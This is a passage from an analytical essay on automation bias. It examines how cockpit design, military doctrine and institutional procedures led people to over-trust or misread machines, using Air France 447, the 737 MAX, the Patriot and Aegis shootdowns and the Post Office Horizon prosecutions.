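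The BEA made 41 recommendations, which covered training, the interface and much else. It wanted pilots to practise stalls at high altitude and to face surprises in the simulator. For the interface, it asked regulators to consider:

- a specific warning when the computers detect unreliable speeds
- a visual sign to accompany the stall warning
- flight directors that the crew must switch back on, and that don't contradict the stall warning
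- a stall warning that still works at very low measured speeds
- a display of the angle of attack.

Air France had already replaced the probes and, in the summer of 2009, added a simulator session on high-altitude flight in alternate law. The interface changes took longer. The file on the recommended warning for unreliable speeds was closed in 2019, with the regulator's response rated only "partially adequate".

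### The 737 MAX: pilots against a faulty automatic function

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and at a high angle of attack they tend to push its nose up. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counteract this. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US accident investigators, describes how the original version worked:

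1. MCAS became active when the pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted and either one of the two angle-of-attack sensors gave a reading above a threshold.
2. It then moved the stabilizer, the horizontal surface at the tail, to push the nose down.
3. The pilots could stop or reverse this with the trim switches on the control wheel.
4. If the high reading persisted, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

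To stop MCAS for good, the pilots had to use two cutout switches, which disconnect the electric motor from the stabilizer. They could then adjust the stabilizer only by hand. A single faulty sensor was enough to make MCAS push the nose down on an aircraft that was flying normally, and this happened on three flights.

| Flight | Left sensor's reading above the right's | What the crew did | Outcome |
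|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, the flight before the crash | About 20° | Countered MCAS with the trim switches, then used the cutout switches and trimmed by hand | Landed |
| Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | About 20° | Countered MCAS with the trim switches more than 20 times in six minutes, the last few times incompletely | 189 people died |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302, 10 March 2019 | About 59° | Countered MCAS twice, then used the cutout switches, but seem to have switched the motor back on about half a minute before impact | 157 people died |

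Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate when it shouldn't. It assumed that pilots would readily recognize the movement, counteract it without exceptional skill or strength, immediately trim away the extra force on the controls, and follow the memorized procedure for a runaway stabilizer. Guidance from the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), allowed these assumptions. Boeing therefore classed the hazard as "major", which carried less strict safety requirements than the more serious classes, "hazardous" and "catastrophic".

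Boeing also had pilots try out the failure in a simulator. But the simulator only moved the stabilizer as MCAS would have, and did not reproduce the faulty sensor behind the movement. On the real flights, that sensor also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the speed and altitude readings disagreed. Those pilots therefore had to sort out several problems before they could identify the right procedure, while the test pilots had only one. Even the Lion Air crew that landed safely went through three checklists and switched the motor back on once, and the trouble returned almost immediately.

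The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alerts could affect pilots' responses. It made seven recommendations to the FAA, including that manufacturers assess the effect of all the alerts a failure could cause, and that the FAA develop better methods for checking assumptions about pilots. A joint study by the FAA and the industry had already reported in 2002 that there was no way to evaluate how likely human error was with a particular design.

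The NTSB worked from preliminary accident reports. According to AVweb's *NTSB Addresses Unexpected Pilot Behavior, Multiple Alarms*, its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, emphasized that the NTSB's report did not analyse the accident pilots' actions. A different crew might have coped better, as one did on the earlier Lion Air flight. But Boeing's safety case required nearly every crew to cope, and only one of the three crews did.

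### How far the accidents support Kahn and colleagues

Kahn and colleagues present both cases as illustrations of how design can induce automation bias, but neither is a clear-cut example. The Air France crew failed to act on a correct warning, which is under-reliance, although the flying pilot may also have relied too much on the flight director. Because the cockpit was giving him contradictory outputs, he needed to know which one to trust, and advice to trust the machine less would have been useless.

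The 737 MAX pilots did not accept what MCAS was doing either. The crew of Lion Air 610 resisted it more than twenty times. Boeing, if anyone, relied too heavily on pilots responding in a way it had not tested under realistic conditions.

Kahn and colleagues put much of the blame in the MAX case on poor communication, because Boeing had not adequately told pilots about MCAS. This criticism may well be fair, but the sentence they quote from the NTSB concerns Boeing's assumptions about pilots' responses and doesn't show that better information would have prevented the crashes. There is reason to doubt that it would have, because a correct instruction did not prevent the second crash. On 7 November 2018, nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered an addition to the flight manual that described the effects of a faulty sensor and instructed pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them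 in that position for the rest of the flight. Four months later the Ethiopian crew did use the switches. But the stabilizer was still pushing the nose down, so they had to keep pulling on the control column, and the data suggest that they then restored the power.

The accidents are also weak evidence about the two design philosophies. Air France 447 stalled only after it had lost the hard limit meant to prevent a stall. On the 737 MAX, pilots had the final authority to override MCAS, as Boeing's philosophy requires. But an override with the trim switches lasted only five seconds, so they had to repeat it again and again while dealing with other alarms.

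Kahn and colleagues make a stronger case about the handover from machine to human. Automation usually disengages when something is wrong, so pilots take over in harder conditions than they normally fly in, without having followed what led up to them. On Air France 447, the pilot also took over an aircraft that responded differently from usual in roll. An interface can make the handover easier by showing what has failed and what to do first.

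They also report the concern that automation erodes pilots' skills. "Lost practice" only partly describes the Air France copilots, who had never trained for manual flight at that altitude and so had no such skill to lose. An internal Air France review found that some long-haul pilots' flying ability was poor, which fits erosion, but it didn't compare the same pilots before and after years of automated flying. Studies of doctors have looked for such a decline more directly. The remedy for an airline is much the same in either case, because pilots who seldom fly by hand at work need to do it somewhere else.

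### Simulator experiments on pilots and students

We can't learn from accidents how often pilots accept a machine's mistakes, because nobody investigates the flights on which pilots caught them. Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues measured this in experiments published between 1998 and 2001, some with professional pilots and some with students. They planted failures in a simulated flight and counted how often people missed them.

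In *Automation Bias: Decision Making and Performance in High-Tech Cockpits* (1998), 25 airline pilots each flew a simulator alone, using modern automated equipment. The automation sometimes failed to carry out an instruction properly, for example by not capturing a new altitude or heading. It gave no alert, but the instruments showed the discrepancy. The pilots made omission errors by missing about 55% of these failures.

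The experiment also included a false message that an engine was on fire, while the other engine indicators were normal. Every pilot who received the message eventually shut the engine down. When they described their decisions afterwards, pilots tended to remember other signs of fire that had not been there. This suggests that they had not knowingly acted on the message alone as a precaution, since they would then have had no need of those signs. Such a precaution might have been sensible even on fairly weak evidence, because an airliner can fly on its remaining engine and a pilot who ignores a real fire risks losing the aircraft.

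The pilots' experiment had no group that flew without automation. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999) compared people with and without automation on a much simpler task, in which 80 students tracked a target and watched a set of gauges. Half of them had a computer aid that monitored the gauges and was usually right. On events that the aid failed to report, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid recommended something wrong, students followed it about 65% of the time, although they knew that the gauges were completely reliable.

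Students without the aid almost never missed an event, so the students could read the gauges, but the aid changed how much they looked at them. These failures were on selected events and don't mean that the aid made the students worse overall, because it was right about most things. A laboratory task also lacks the consequences of a real flight. But the experimenters packed several failures into a short session, which ought to have made people suspicious, whereas a pilot who hasn't seen a failure for years has less reason to check.

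#### Whether a second person helps

Airliners have two pilots partly so that each can catch the other's mistakes. In *Automation Bias and Errors: Are Crews Better Than Individuals?* (2000), Skitka and colleagues compared students working in pairs with students working alone. The pairs missed events that the automated aid did not report, and followed its wrong recommendations, as often as the individuals did.

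Students who have just met may not know how to work as a crew, so the researchers repeated the test with professional aircrews in *Aircrews and Automation Bias: The Advantages of Teamwork?* (2001). The two-person crews still showed the bias, with no clear advantage over pilots who had flown alone. The false memories of an engine fire also persisted.

One likely reason is that two people at the same display do not check it independently. They see the same message, have the same experience of it being right, and may each expect the other to look further. Two reviewers who each miss half of the errors would together miss a quarter if they worked independently, but half if they always missed the same ones. This is a problem for any rule that only adds a person, including the requirement in EU law that two people verify certain biometric identifications.

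A second person can still be useful when the two have different tasks. On Air France 447, the monitoring pilot noticed the climb by comparing instruments, and the BEA thought his instructions would have been enough in the short term if his colleague had followed them fully. The monitoring pilot then went back to diagnosing the failure. The captain had implicitly left the less experienced copilot in charge, and after the autopilot disconnected, the monitoring pilot took over the leadership without either of them saying so. Regulations required no special teamwork training for a crew of two copilots. The weakness was in how the two worked together, and the captain returned too late to correct it.

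#### Whether training or prompts help

The 2000 experiment also tested training. Students who learned about automation bias and the errors it causes made fewer commission errors than students who received only ordinary instructions, but just as many omission errors. This is probably because a recommendation on the screen can prompt a trained person to remember the lesson and check. When the aid misses something, nothing appears on the screen, so she would have to keep checking all the time.

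The researchers tried similar training with professional crews and also displayed prompts to verify what the automation had done. Neither had a detectable effect. A crew's performance on an earlier flight without these measures was a better predictor of how well it did, as was the importance of the event. The training may have added little because pilots already knew the lesson. A routine prompt is also easy to overlook, and it doesn't require the pilot to do anything.

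These findings are part of the evidence behind Parasuraman and Manzey's negative verdict on training, but the experiment with crews was small and could have missed a modest benefit. It also didn't test the kind of training the BEA recommended after Air France 447, in which pilots practise flying by hand and experience unexpected failures rather than just being told that automation fails.

#### Which kinds of accountability help

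In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka and colleagues told some students that they would have to account for their performance. Students accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors. Holding students accountable for a narrower part of the job, such as tracking the target, did not have the same benefit.

The 1998 experiment had tried something similar on the pilots, and it made no significant difference. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors, whichever group they were in. This is only a correlation, found after the fact in a small sample. Conscientious pilots may both feel accountable and check more, and announcing an interview would not make other pilots conscientious.

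Professional pilots already answer for their flights, so the researchers' instruction may have added little to the responsibility they felt. The students started with almost none, so the instruction could affect them more. If this explanation is right, accountability will help most where reviewers have little stake in the result, as with the temporary workers who approve a machine's decisions on a screen. Later experiments with AI have tried to create such a stake with money.

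The students' results also suggest that it matters what people are held accountable for. An employer who measures only how many cases a reviewer handles per hour holds her accountable for speed, and the fastest way to handle a case is to accept the machine's answer.

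## Patriot and Aegis: similar air-defence systems under different rules

Armed forces control how their people use a machine more closely than almost any other employer does. They write the doctrine (the official guidance on how to fight), choose the default settings, and decide who operates the system and how those people train. Kahn and colleagues use two American air-defence systems to show how such choices can encourage or discourage automation bias. The Army's Patriot, based on land, and the Navy's Aegis, carried on warships, both track aircraft and missiles by radar and guide interceptor missiles towards them. According to Kahn and colleagues, the Army taught its crews to favour the system's judgment, while the Navy taught its crews to favour their own.

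### From manual identification to automatic fire

Both systems can run at four levels of automation. In the table, a track is an object that the radar is following.

| Patriot | Aegis | What the system does | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual identification | Manual identification | Follows the track | Labels it friend, unknown or hostile, and decides whether to fire |
| Automatic identification | Identification doctrines (rules that the crew can switch on separately) | Labels the track | Decides whether to fire |
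| Semiautomatic engagement | Auto SM | Labels tracks and picks out the threats | Gives the order to fire |
| Automatic engagement | Auto-Special | Fires at threats that meet preset conditions | Can stop the engagement |

If the operator does nothing, the system launches a missile in automatic mode but not in semiautomatic mode.

Both systems label a track using its location and speed, its electronic emissions, and a radio check called Identification Friend or Foe (IFF). The system sends a query, and a friendly aircraft replies with a code. A correct reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder would not reply either.

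Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot because a ballistic missile leaves operators very little time. On an Aegis ship, several qualified officers and sailors help identify a track, and they can do so by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, warned crews that the IFF equipment might be faulty and told them to send aircraft to an unidentified contact. But it also told them to assume the contact was an enemy if time was short and no correct reply came. A crew in a hurry would then reach the same answer as a crew that trusted the equipment completely. The evidence for the Navy's approach relies heavily on this one manual, so the two services may have differed less in practice than on paper.

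### How Patriot crews came to trust the automatic mode

The Army had not always preferred automatic engagement. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how its view changed. Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory and has worked with Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years. He writes that engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, an earlier system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot watches lower, more crowded airspace, where objects are much easier to confuse with one another. Early studies suggested that the automatic mode was unsuitable against ordinary aircraft, and when Patriot entered service in 1984, the guidance was that crews should not use it.

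This reversed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles because engaging a ballistic missile is too quick and complicated for a person to control each step. The Army was delighted with the results, and Hawley thinks its self-congratulation turned into unwarranted trust.

The record did not justify so much confidence. Scientists disputed how many Scuds Patriot had stopped, and there were anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft. A timing error in the software also kept one battery from intercepting a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks (Ding 2024, *Machine Failing*). Specialists knew of the error and had written a correction, but they had not treated it as urgent because they didn't expect crews to run the computer for long periods without restarting it.

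After the war, the Army staffed Patriot with less experienced crews and gave them less training. Hawley warned of the dangers in an unpublished 1992 paper and argued with the people developing the system and its training, but failed to persuade them. He has an obvious interest in showing that he was right, but British and American inquiries also found that the Army had trained its crews to trust the system.

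The training consisted largely of what the Army's board of inquiry later called "rote drills". Crews qualified by correctly following a procedure that assumed the system had identified the target correctly, so a trainee could pass without ever having to decide that the display was wrong. Long, quiet shifts made the job harder. A general who asked for help after the 2003 accidents described the work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

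### One minute to identify a Tornado

Patriot's mission in the 2003 invasion of Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no general role against aircraft, but crews could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's emissions.

Early on 23 March, local time, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, reports that a symbol on the Patriot crew's display indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an IFF query and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they followed the rules of engagement when they fired, killing both of the Tornado's crew.

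The inquiry found errors in nearly everything on which the crew's decision depended:

- The computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile was broad enough to cover models from all over the world. A definition limited to the known Iraqi threat would have been much tighter.
- The Tornado's IFF was not working, probably because of a power failure that the cockpit didn't display.
- The battery could query the encrypted IFF code but did not have the simpler code that all coalition aircraft also used.
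- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew reached headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and had little idea what else was in the air.
- Training had concentrated on general types of threat, with little on Iraqi weapons or on recognizing false alarms.

Leaving the decision to fire at the Tornado to a person did not prevent the error. Kahn and colleagues report that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semiautomatic mode and an operator confirmed the engagement. A confirmation step is useful if the operator has information that the system lacks, or can get it in time. The Patriot crew had a symbol, an IFF check that got no reply, and a minute to decide. It is doubtful whether they showed automation bias under the narrow definition that Jovchevski and colleagues prefer, which requires accessible evidence against the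 machine.

The crew could have waited, and the inquiry thought the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had taught them to react quickly and engage early, and if the missile had been real, waiting might have killed them. A tighter definition, the missing code or a working link to headquarters would have reduced the risk without requiring the crew to endanger themselves by waiting.

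### A safeguard that misfired

Two days later, an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot battery, mistaking it for an enemy battery. Nobody was hurt. About a week after that, Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, even though commanders had introduced a safeguard by then.

After the loss of the Tornado, batteries kept their launchers on standby. The system stayed in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready, which let commanders check each target again. Then radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director, who supervised several batteries from battalion headquarters, ordered them to bring their launchers to ready. According to Hawley, he only wanted to prepare. But because the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor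 found no ballistic missile, and its seeker picked up the F/A-18 instead.

The tactical director either didn't know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. Commanders had added a human decision on top of the automatic mode without changing the mode, so an order that sounded like preparation allowed the batteries to fire. Such a safeguard needs a separate command for firing, or at least operators who have practised with the new arrangement.

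An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not stopped the engagement after the launch. Hawley considers the recommendation unfair and attributes it to hindsight. A reprimand after the event also differs from the accountability that helped in the experiments, where students knew beforehand that they would have to answer for their accuracy.

### Four thousand friendly flights for every missile

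The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's part in the war and still judged its missile defence a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended and hit at least eight. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties over the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for each of these missiles.

Hawley counts 11 engagements, two of them against friendly aircraft, the Tornado and the F/A-18. (Ding counts three in 12 because he includes the F-16, but Patriot never fired at it.) Patriot units thus shot at only about one friendly flight in 20,000, but nearly one in five of their engagements was against a friendly aircraft. When almost everything in the sky is friendly, even a low rate of false identifications accounts for a large share of the alarms. Training that might suit a massive missile attack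 was therefore dangerous in Iraq. The Board concluded that Patriot's largely automatic operation was poorly suited to these conditions, and it called for more operator control, with changes to software, displays and training.

It also found that the encrypted IFF had performed very badly, as it had in many exercises before the war, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Pilots already feared flying near Patriot batteries because the radars often locked on to them. Organizations can dismiss such reports for years, as the Post Office did, with far worse results.

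### What the Army changed, and whether it worked

The quickest response was to take the decision to fire away from the batteries. After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which controls Patriot units in operations, allowed them to fire only with its specific permission, even in self-defence. Patriot fired no more missiles in that war. The restriction could have been disastrous, because getting permission can take longer than a ballistic missile takes to arrive, but no more enemy missiles came. The Air Force still held this authority in 2017.

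The Army also officially accepted that the system could be wrong. It added oversight of decisions to fire, included incidents like those of 2003 in its training, and taught crews how to question the system's classification. Hawley regards the first of these as perhaps the most important change. But training courses did not get much longer, and operators still moved to other jobs before they were really proficient. In tests of new Patriot software, errors like those of 2003 still occurred, especially when events departed from the script.

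He gives no error rates, so crews may have improved without becoming reliable. The absence of further accidents in that war doesn't show the new training worked either, because the Air Force's restriction had stopped the firing.

Hawley is also sceptical of legal requirements for "positive human control". American missile defences have operated under such requirements for about 20 years, but nobody has clearly defined the phrase, and officials have been satisfied with little more than a person at the console. In his view, if that person lacks adequate training, the system is in practice fully automatic.

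Ding doubts that better crews would have made much difference, since they had so little time and information. He places the main cause much earlier, in how the Army bought the software. The manufacturer, Raytheon, worked through a fixed sequence from requirements to testing, and by the time operators could show what was wrong, it was too late to change the basic design. This argument is convincing for the broad missile definition and the poor IFF, but less so for the F/A-18, where part of the problem was an improvised procedure that no software developer could have tested in advance.

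### The Vincennes: correct data, wrong conclusion

On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian speedboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 appeared on its radar. About four minutes later, the captain had to decide whether to fire. His crew had told him that the aircraft was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them, but it was an airliner and was climbing. The Vincennes fired two missiles, killing all 290 people on the airliner.

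The official investigation, the Fogarty report, found that Aegis had supplied accurate data, including altitudes that showed the aircraft climbing. Kahn and colleagues go further and write that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian. Ding, citing the Fogarty report, says only that the data were accurate. The difference matters because ignoring a "civilian" label would mean the crew rejected the system's judgment, while misreading altitudes would mean they failed to understand its output.

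The crew had good reasons to expect an attack. An Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, a year earlier, intelligence had warned of an assault that weekend, and the Vincennes was already in combat. The investigators concluded that the crew had unconsciously made the evidence fit the attack they expected.

Later researchers put more of the blame on the display. It showed altitude but not whether it was rising or falling, so operators had to compare readings taken at different times, in their heads or on paper. Matt Jaffe, an engineer who had served in Vietnam on ships with older versions of the system, had argued for a rate-of-change indicator during development and lost. Some of the crew may also have mistaken the decreasing distance to the aircraft for decreasing altitude.

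According to another reconstruction, Aegis may have automatically changed the airliner's track number to the one another ship was using for it, and reassigned the old number to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier far away. Anyone who then asked about the old number would have received accurate information about the Navy aircraft, which was descending, instead of the airliner.

If this is right, the crew's error had little to do with distrust of computers, since they queried the system and believed the answer. Kahn and colleagues treat the Vincennes as a case of bias against automation, which fits their picture of the Navy, but a confusing display explains the evidence at least as well. A doctrine that gives people more authority doesn't help if they can't tell what the system is reporting.

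Peacetime tests had not prepared crews for this either. The General Accounting Office, which audits the US government, finished its research on Aegis tests before the shootdown and reported on it three weeks afterwards. In the tests it examined, crews could work out roughly when a threat would come, from which direction and what kind it would be.

### The Gettysburg: relying on equipment that had failed

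Kahn and colleagues published their comparison in November 2024. A month later, another Aegis crew fired at friendly aircraft, this time because the crew relied too much on automatic identification.

In the early hours of 22 December, local time, the cruiser USS Gettysburg was defending the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea against drones and missiles from the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen. Two of the carrier's F/A-18 jets were coming in to land. The Gettysburg mistook them for Houthi cruise missiles and fired at both within about a minute. The two crew members of the first jet ejected just before the missile hit. The second missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind the second jet. The Gettysburg had targeted a third jet but did not fire.

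The Navy released its investigation a year later, with many of the conclusions blacked out. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the ship's IFF had failed repeatedly during the deployment, and so had Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions. The sailors on watch did not know that the IFF was down that night, and they believed that all the friendly aircraft had landed. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the investigators described an "expectation and false belief" that both systems were working.

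The crew therefore took the lack of a friendly signal as information about the jets, when the cause was their own broken equipment. The Navy's 1991 manual had warned of this fault. Even if Navy crews were still taught about it in 2024, a general warning that IFF can fail is much less useful than a report that it has failed that night. The ship needed a procedure for getting that report to the people on watch.

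Other sources of information were also weak. The ship had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and the radar on an early-warning aircraft overhead had problems. After someone radioed, "Stop shooting at us", the officer in charge of the watch for the strike group (the carrier and its escorts) did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes.

U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists three contributing causes: too little training with the rest of the strike group, poor cohesion within the group, and a "lack of forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that nobody on board challenged the captain's picture of events firmly enough. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group and had no part in planning that day's air strikes. Kahn and colleagues count having several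 people at the consoles among the signs of the Navy's preference for human judgment, but this was not enough when those people shared the same false belief.

The investigators judged the captain's decision wrong given the information he had, and the Navy removed him from command. It has since spent more than $55 million on fixing Aegis software, including an IFF problem that also affected other ships, and has started 15 training initiatives. TWZ quotes officials who are pleased with the speed of the repairs, but the spending and training don't show whether crews now make fewer mistakes.

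### What the comparison can support

If Army doctrine encouraged too much reliance and Navy doctrine too little, we would expect Patriot crews to accept wrong identifications and Aegis crews to reject right ones. The Tornado case fits this pattern, but the Vincennes case fits only if the crew distrusted the system. The Gettysburg case doesn't fit, because the crew trusted equipment that had failed. Three or four accidents over 36 years are far too few to establish a pattern.

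The services also had different jobs. An isolated battery with a minute to stop a missile can't work like a cruiser with a room full of specialists and several minutes to respond. The Army might have had good reason to choose more automation even if both services understood the risks equally well. If Navy crews did make fewer mistakes, the extra time could explain it as easily as the doctrine.

To compare the two services' records, we would need to know how many hostile and friendly tracks each service's crews faced and how many of each they identified correctly. For Patriot, the nine missiles engaged in 2003 are a small part of this, and the public summary doesn't count the false tracks that crews rejected. For Aegis, Air Force Times reports that the Houthis tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times in a little over a year, but not how often crews correctly held their fire. Without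 these figures, we can't say that the Navy's approach is safer.

The Army's history is better evidence that organizations influence how much crews rely on automation. In 1984 the Army told crews not to use automatic mode, but by 2002 that mode was the default. Upgrades had given Patriot a new task in the meantime, but it still handled ambiguous tracks unreliably. The Army chose to rely on automatic mode more widely, taught its crews to do the same, and shortened the training that might have made them more critical of it. The inquiries can connect these choices to the decision to fire at the Tornado, but they can't establish how many of the same crews would have held their fire under different rules.

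## The Post Office prosecutions: when users objected and the organization trusted the computer

Patriot crews accepted a false identification after the Army had taught them to trust the system. In Britain's post offices, many of the people who used the Horizon computer system every day insisted that it was wrong, and the Post Office, which supplied it, prosecuted them. Horizon was accounting software, not AI, but the Post Office had to decide whom to believe when a person contradicted a machine, and organizations that use AI face the same question.

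### How Horizon produced false shortfalls

Sub-postmasters are self-employed people who run most of Britain's post offices under contract to the Post Office, often inside their own shops. From 1999 the Post Office replaced their paper accounts with Horizon, a computer system it bought from ICL, a computer company owned by Fujitsu. Horizon recorded every sale, payment and delivery of cash, and calculated how much money and stock the branch should hold. At the end of each accounting period, the sub-postmaster counted the money and stock. If the count was lower than Horizon's figure, the branch had a shortfall, which the Post Office expected the sub-postmaster to pay.

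A shortfall could mean that somebody had stolen money, given a customer too much change or miscounted, or that Horizon's figure was wrong. Nobody could tell which from the count alone.

Some of Horizon's faults were simple. In 2015 a sub-postmistress in Dalmellington, Scotland, recorded receiving £8,000 in cash. The screen seemed to freeze, so she kept pressing the key. Horizon recorded the delivery four times, for a total of £32,000, and showed £24,000 as missing. The judge's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (Fraser, 2019) lists another fault first, the receipts and payments mismatch. If a sub-postmaster cancelled a step at the wrong moment while closing her accounts and then carried on, a discrepancy could disappear from her screen but remain in the Post Office's central records.

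Fraser wrote this list for a case that 555 sub-postmasters brought against the Post Office. In its judgment on Horizon's reliability, the High Court (2019) found that faults had created false shortfalls many times. It called the original version, which branches used until 2010, "not remotely robust". It also found that Fujitsu's staff could change a branch's accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had denied for years. In *Note on Potential Appeal of Horizon Judgment* (2019), the Post Office's side acknowledged that it had lost "on virtually every point", except that the judge considered the version then in use relatively robust.

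### What happened to people who complained

Horizon had no button for disputing a shortfall. To start the next accounting period, sub-postmasters had to pay the difference or agree to settle it later. They could ring a helpline, but its staff often told callers that nobody else had the problem. Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, rang for help 91 times. The Post Office sued him for about £25,000. He lost in 2007 and also had to pay its legal costs of about £321,000, which bankrupted him.

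Sub-postmasters also had to confirm that their accounts were correct, and knowingly confirming false accounts is a crime. Jo Hamilton rang the helpline about a shortfall of about £2,000, and when she followed the instructions, the shortfall doubled. She later covered up shortfalls that she could not explain or afford to pay, and pleaded guilty to false accounting after the Post Office agreed to drop a charge of theft. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021. Pleading guilty was a reasonable way to reduce her risk of prison, so her plea was not the strong confirmation of the records that a guilty plea normally seems to be.

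In most of these cases the Post Office was the alleged victim, the investigator and the prosecutor, because English law lets organizations bring private prosecutions. Nobody outside the Post Office had to review the evidence before a case reached court.

About 1,000 people faced prosecution and only 50 to 60 of them avoided conviction, according to City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system*, which reported on the first volume of the public inquiry's findings in July 2025. About 236 went to prison. The inquiry heard that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal. NZ Herald's *Inquiry reveals Post Office scandal drove 13 people to suicide* reports that at least 59 told the inquiry they had contemplated suicide.

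The courts quashed convictions one at a time until Parliament passed an Act in 2024 that quashed them in bulk. The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from ‘re-traumatising’ redress system* (2026) reports that in early 2026 a committee of MPs put the number quashed under the Act at 611. Another 174 people had not answered official letters asking about their convictions, and a lawyer for claimants said that trauma and mistrust left many unable to reply. By 31 July 2026, more than 13,300 claimants had received a total of about £1,666 million, according to the UK government's *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026). There are far more claimants than convictions because thousands of sub-postmasters paid to cover false shortfalls or lost their contracts without going to court.

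### Whose over-reliance it was

A driver who trusts Autopilot too much also decides whether to brake. At the Post Office, sub-postmasters used Horizon, but managers, investigators, prosecutors and finally the courts decided whether its figures were right. Some sub-postmasters believed the figures at first and blamed their own arithmetic, but many doubted them, and their doubts did not change those decisions.

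On Jovchevski and colleagues' narrow definition, it matters who had access to evidence against Horizon. A sub-postmaster had her own count and her memory of the day, but she couldn't see Fujitsu's fault records or the detailed logs of what Horizon had done. The Post Office could ask Fujitsu for the logs and received complaints from across the country, so it was much better placed than any user to discover that Horizon was wrong.

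A user relies too much on a system because of what she believes or fails to check, but an institution can keep relying on it too much because of its procedures, even if many of its staff have doubts. If the contract makes sub-postmasters pay, the helpline treats each call as a separate problem, and investigators only have to find out where the money went, then replacing every investigator with a more sceptical one may not help much. They would still have no instruction to test the computer's figure.

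The Post Office did not count how often sub-postmasters independently reported the same problem and act on the total. Although one person with an unexplained shortfall may well be careless or dishonest, hundreds of such people, many with clean records, suggest a fault in the system. In July 2025, its chair admitted that the Post Office "did not listen to postmasters" (Post Office, 2025).

### Why training and clearer screens would not have been enough

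Better training could have helped sub-postmasters find genuine mistakes, and a screen that responded properly would have prevented the error at Dalmellington. Both improvements were worth making, since each false shortfall avoided would have spared somebody a dispute. But a sub-postmaster who was already sure that Horizon was wrong needed somebody with the power to correct the record, and learning to doubt the system would not have helped her. Legal duties to guard against over-reliance, such as Article 14 of the EU AI Act, would not solve this problem either if they covered only the person at the counter.

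A useful channel for contesting Horizon's output would have let a subpostmaster mark a shortfall as disputed without accepting it as a debt or signing accounts she thought false. It would have given her, or an expert acting for her, the detailed logs. Someone who did not answer to the Post Office's finance or prosecution staff would have decided the dispute and reported similar cases to the engineers. The helpline may have looked like a complaints channel on an organization chart, but it did none of this reliably.

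The obvious drawback is that thieves would dispute their shortfalls too. The Post Office could have limited this by setting a deadline for each investigation and checking the cash in the meantime. Some delay in recovering stolen money would have done much less harm than convicting innocent people. The compensation has also cost far more than most of the shortfalls.

### The presumption that the computer was working

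Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 excluded computer evidence from criminal trials unless the party using it could show that the computer had been operating properly. In 1995 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, asked whether to keep this rule. The Post Office wanted the rule repealed because, according to the Law Gazette, it was concerned that prosecutions might fail if the evidence did not meet the technical requirements. The Commission recommended repeal in 1997, and Parliament repealed the section in a 1999 Act that took effect in 2000, as Horizon was reaching the branches.

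Courts then applied an older presumption that "mechanical instruments" were in order at the time unless there was evidence to the contrary. IALS's *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020) quotes the Commission's wording of this presumption, which the Commission made clear included computers.

In law, a defendant only has to produce some evidence that the computer may have failed, and the prosecution must then prove that it was working. But Fujitsu and the Post Office held the evidence. To get it, defence lawyers had to say what they were looking for, which they often couldn't do without seeing it first. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* points out that sub-postmasters also lacked the computing and accounting skills to find a fault themselves.

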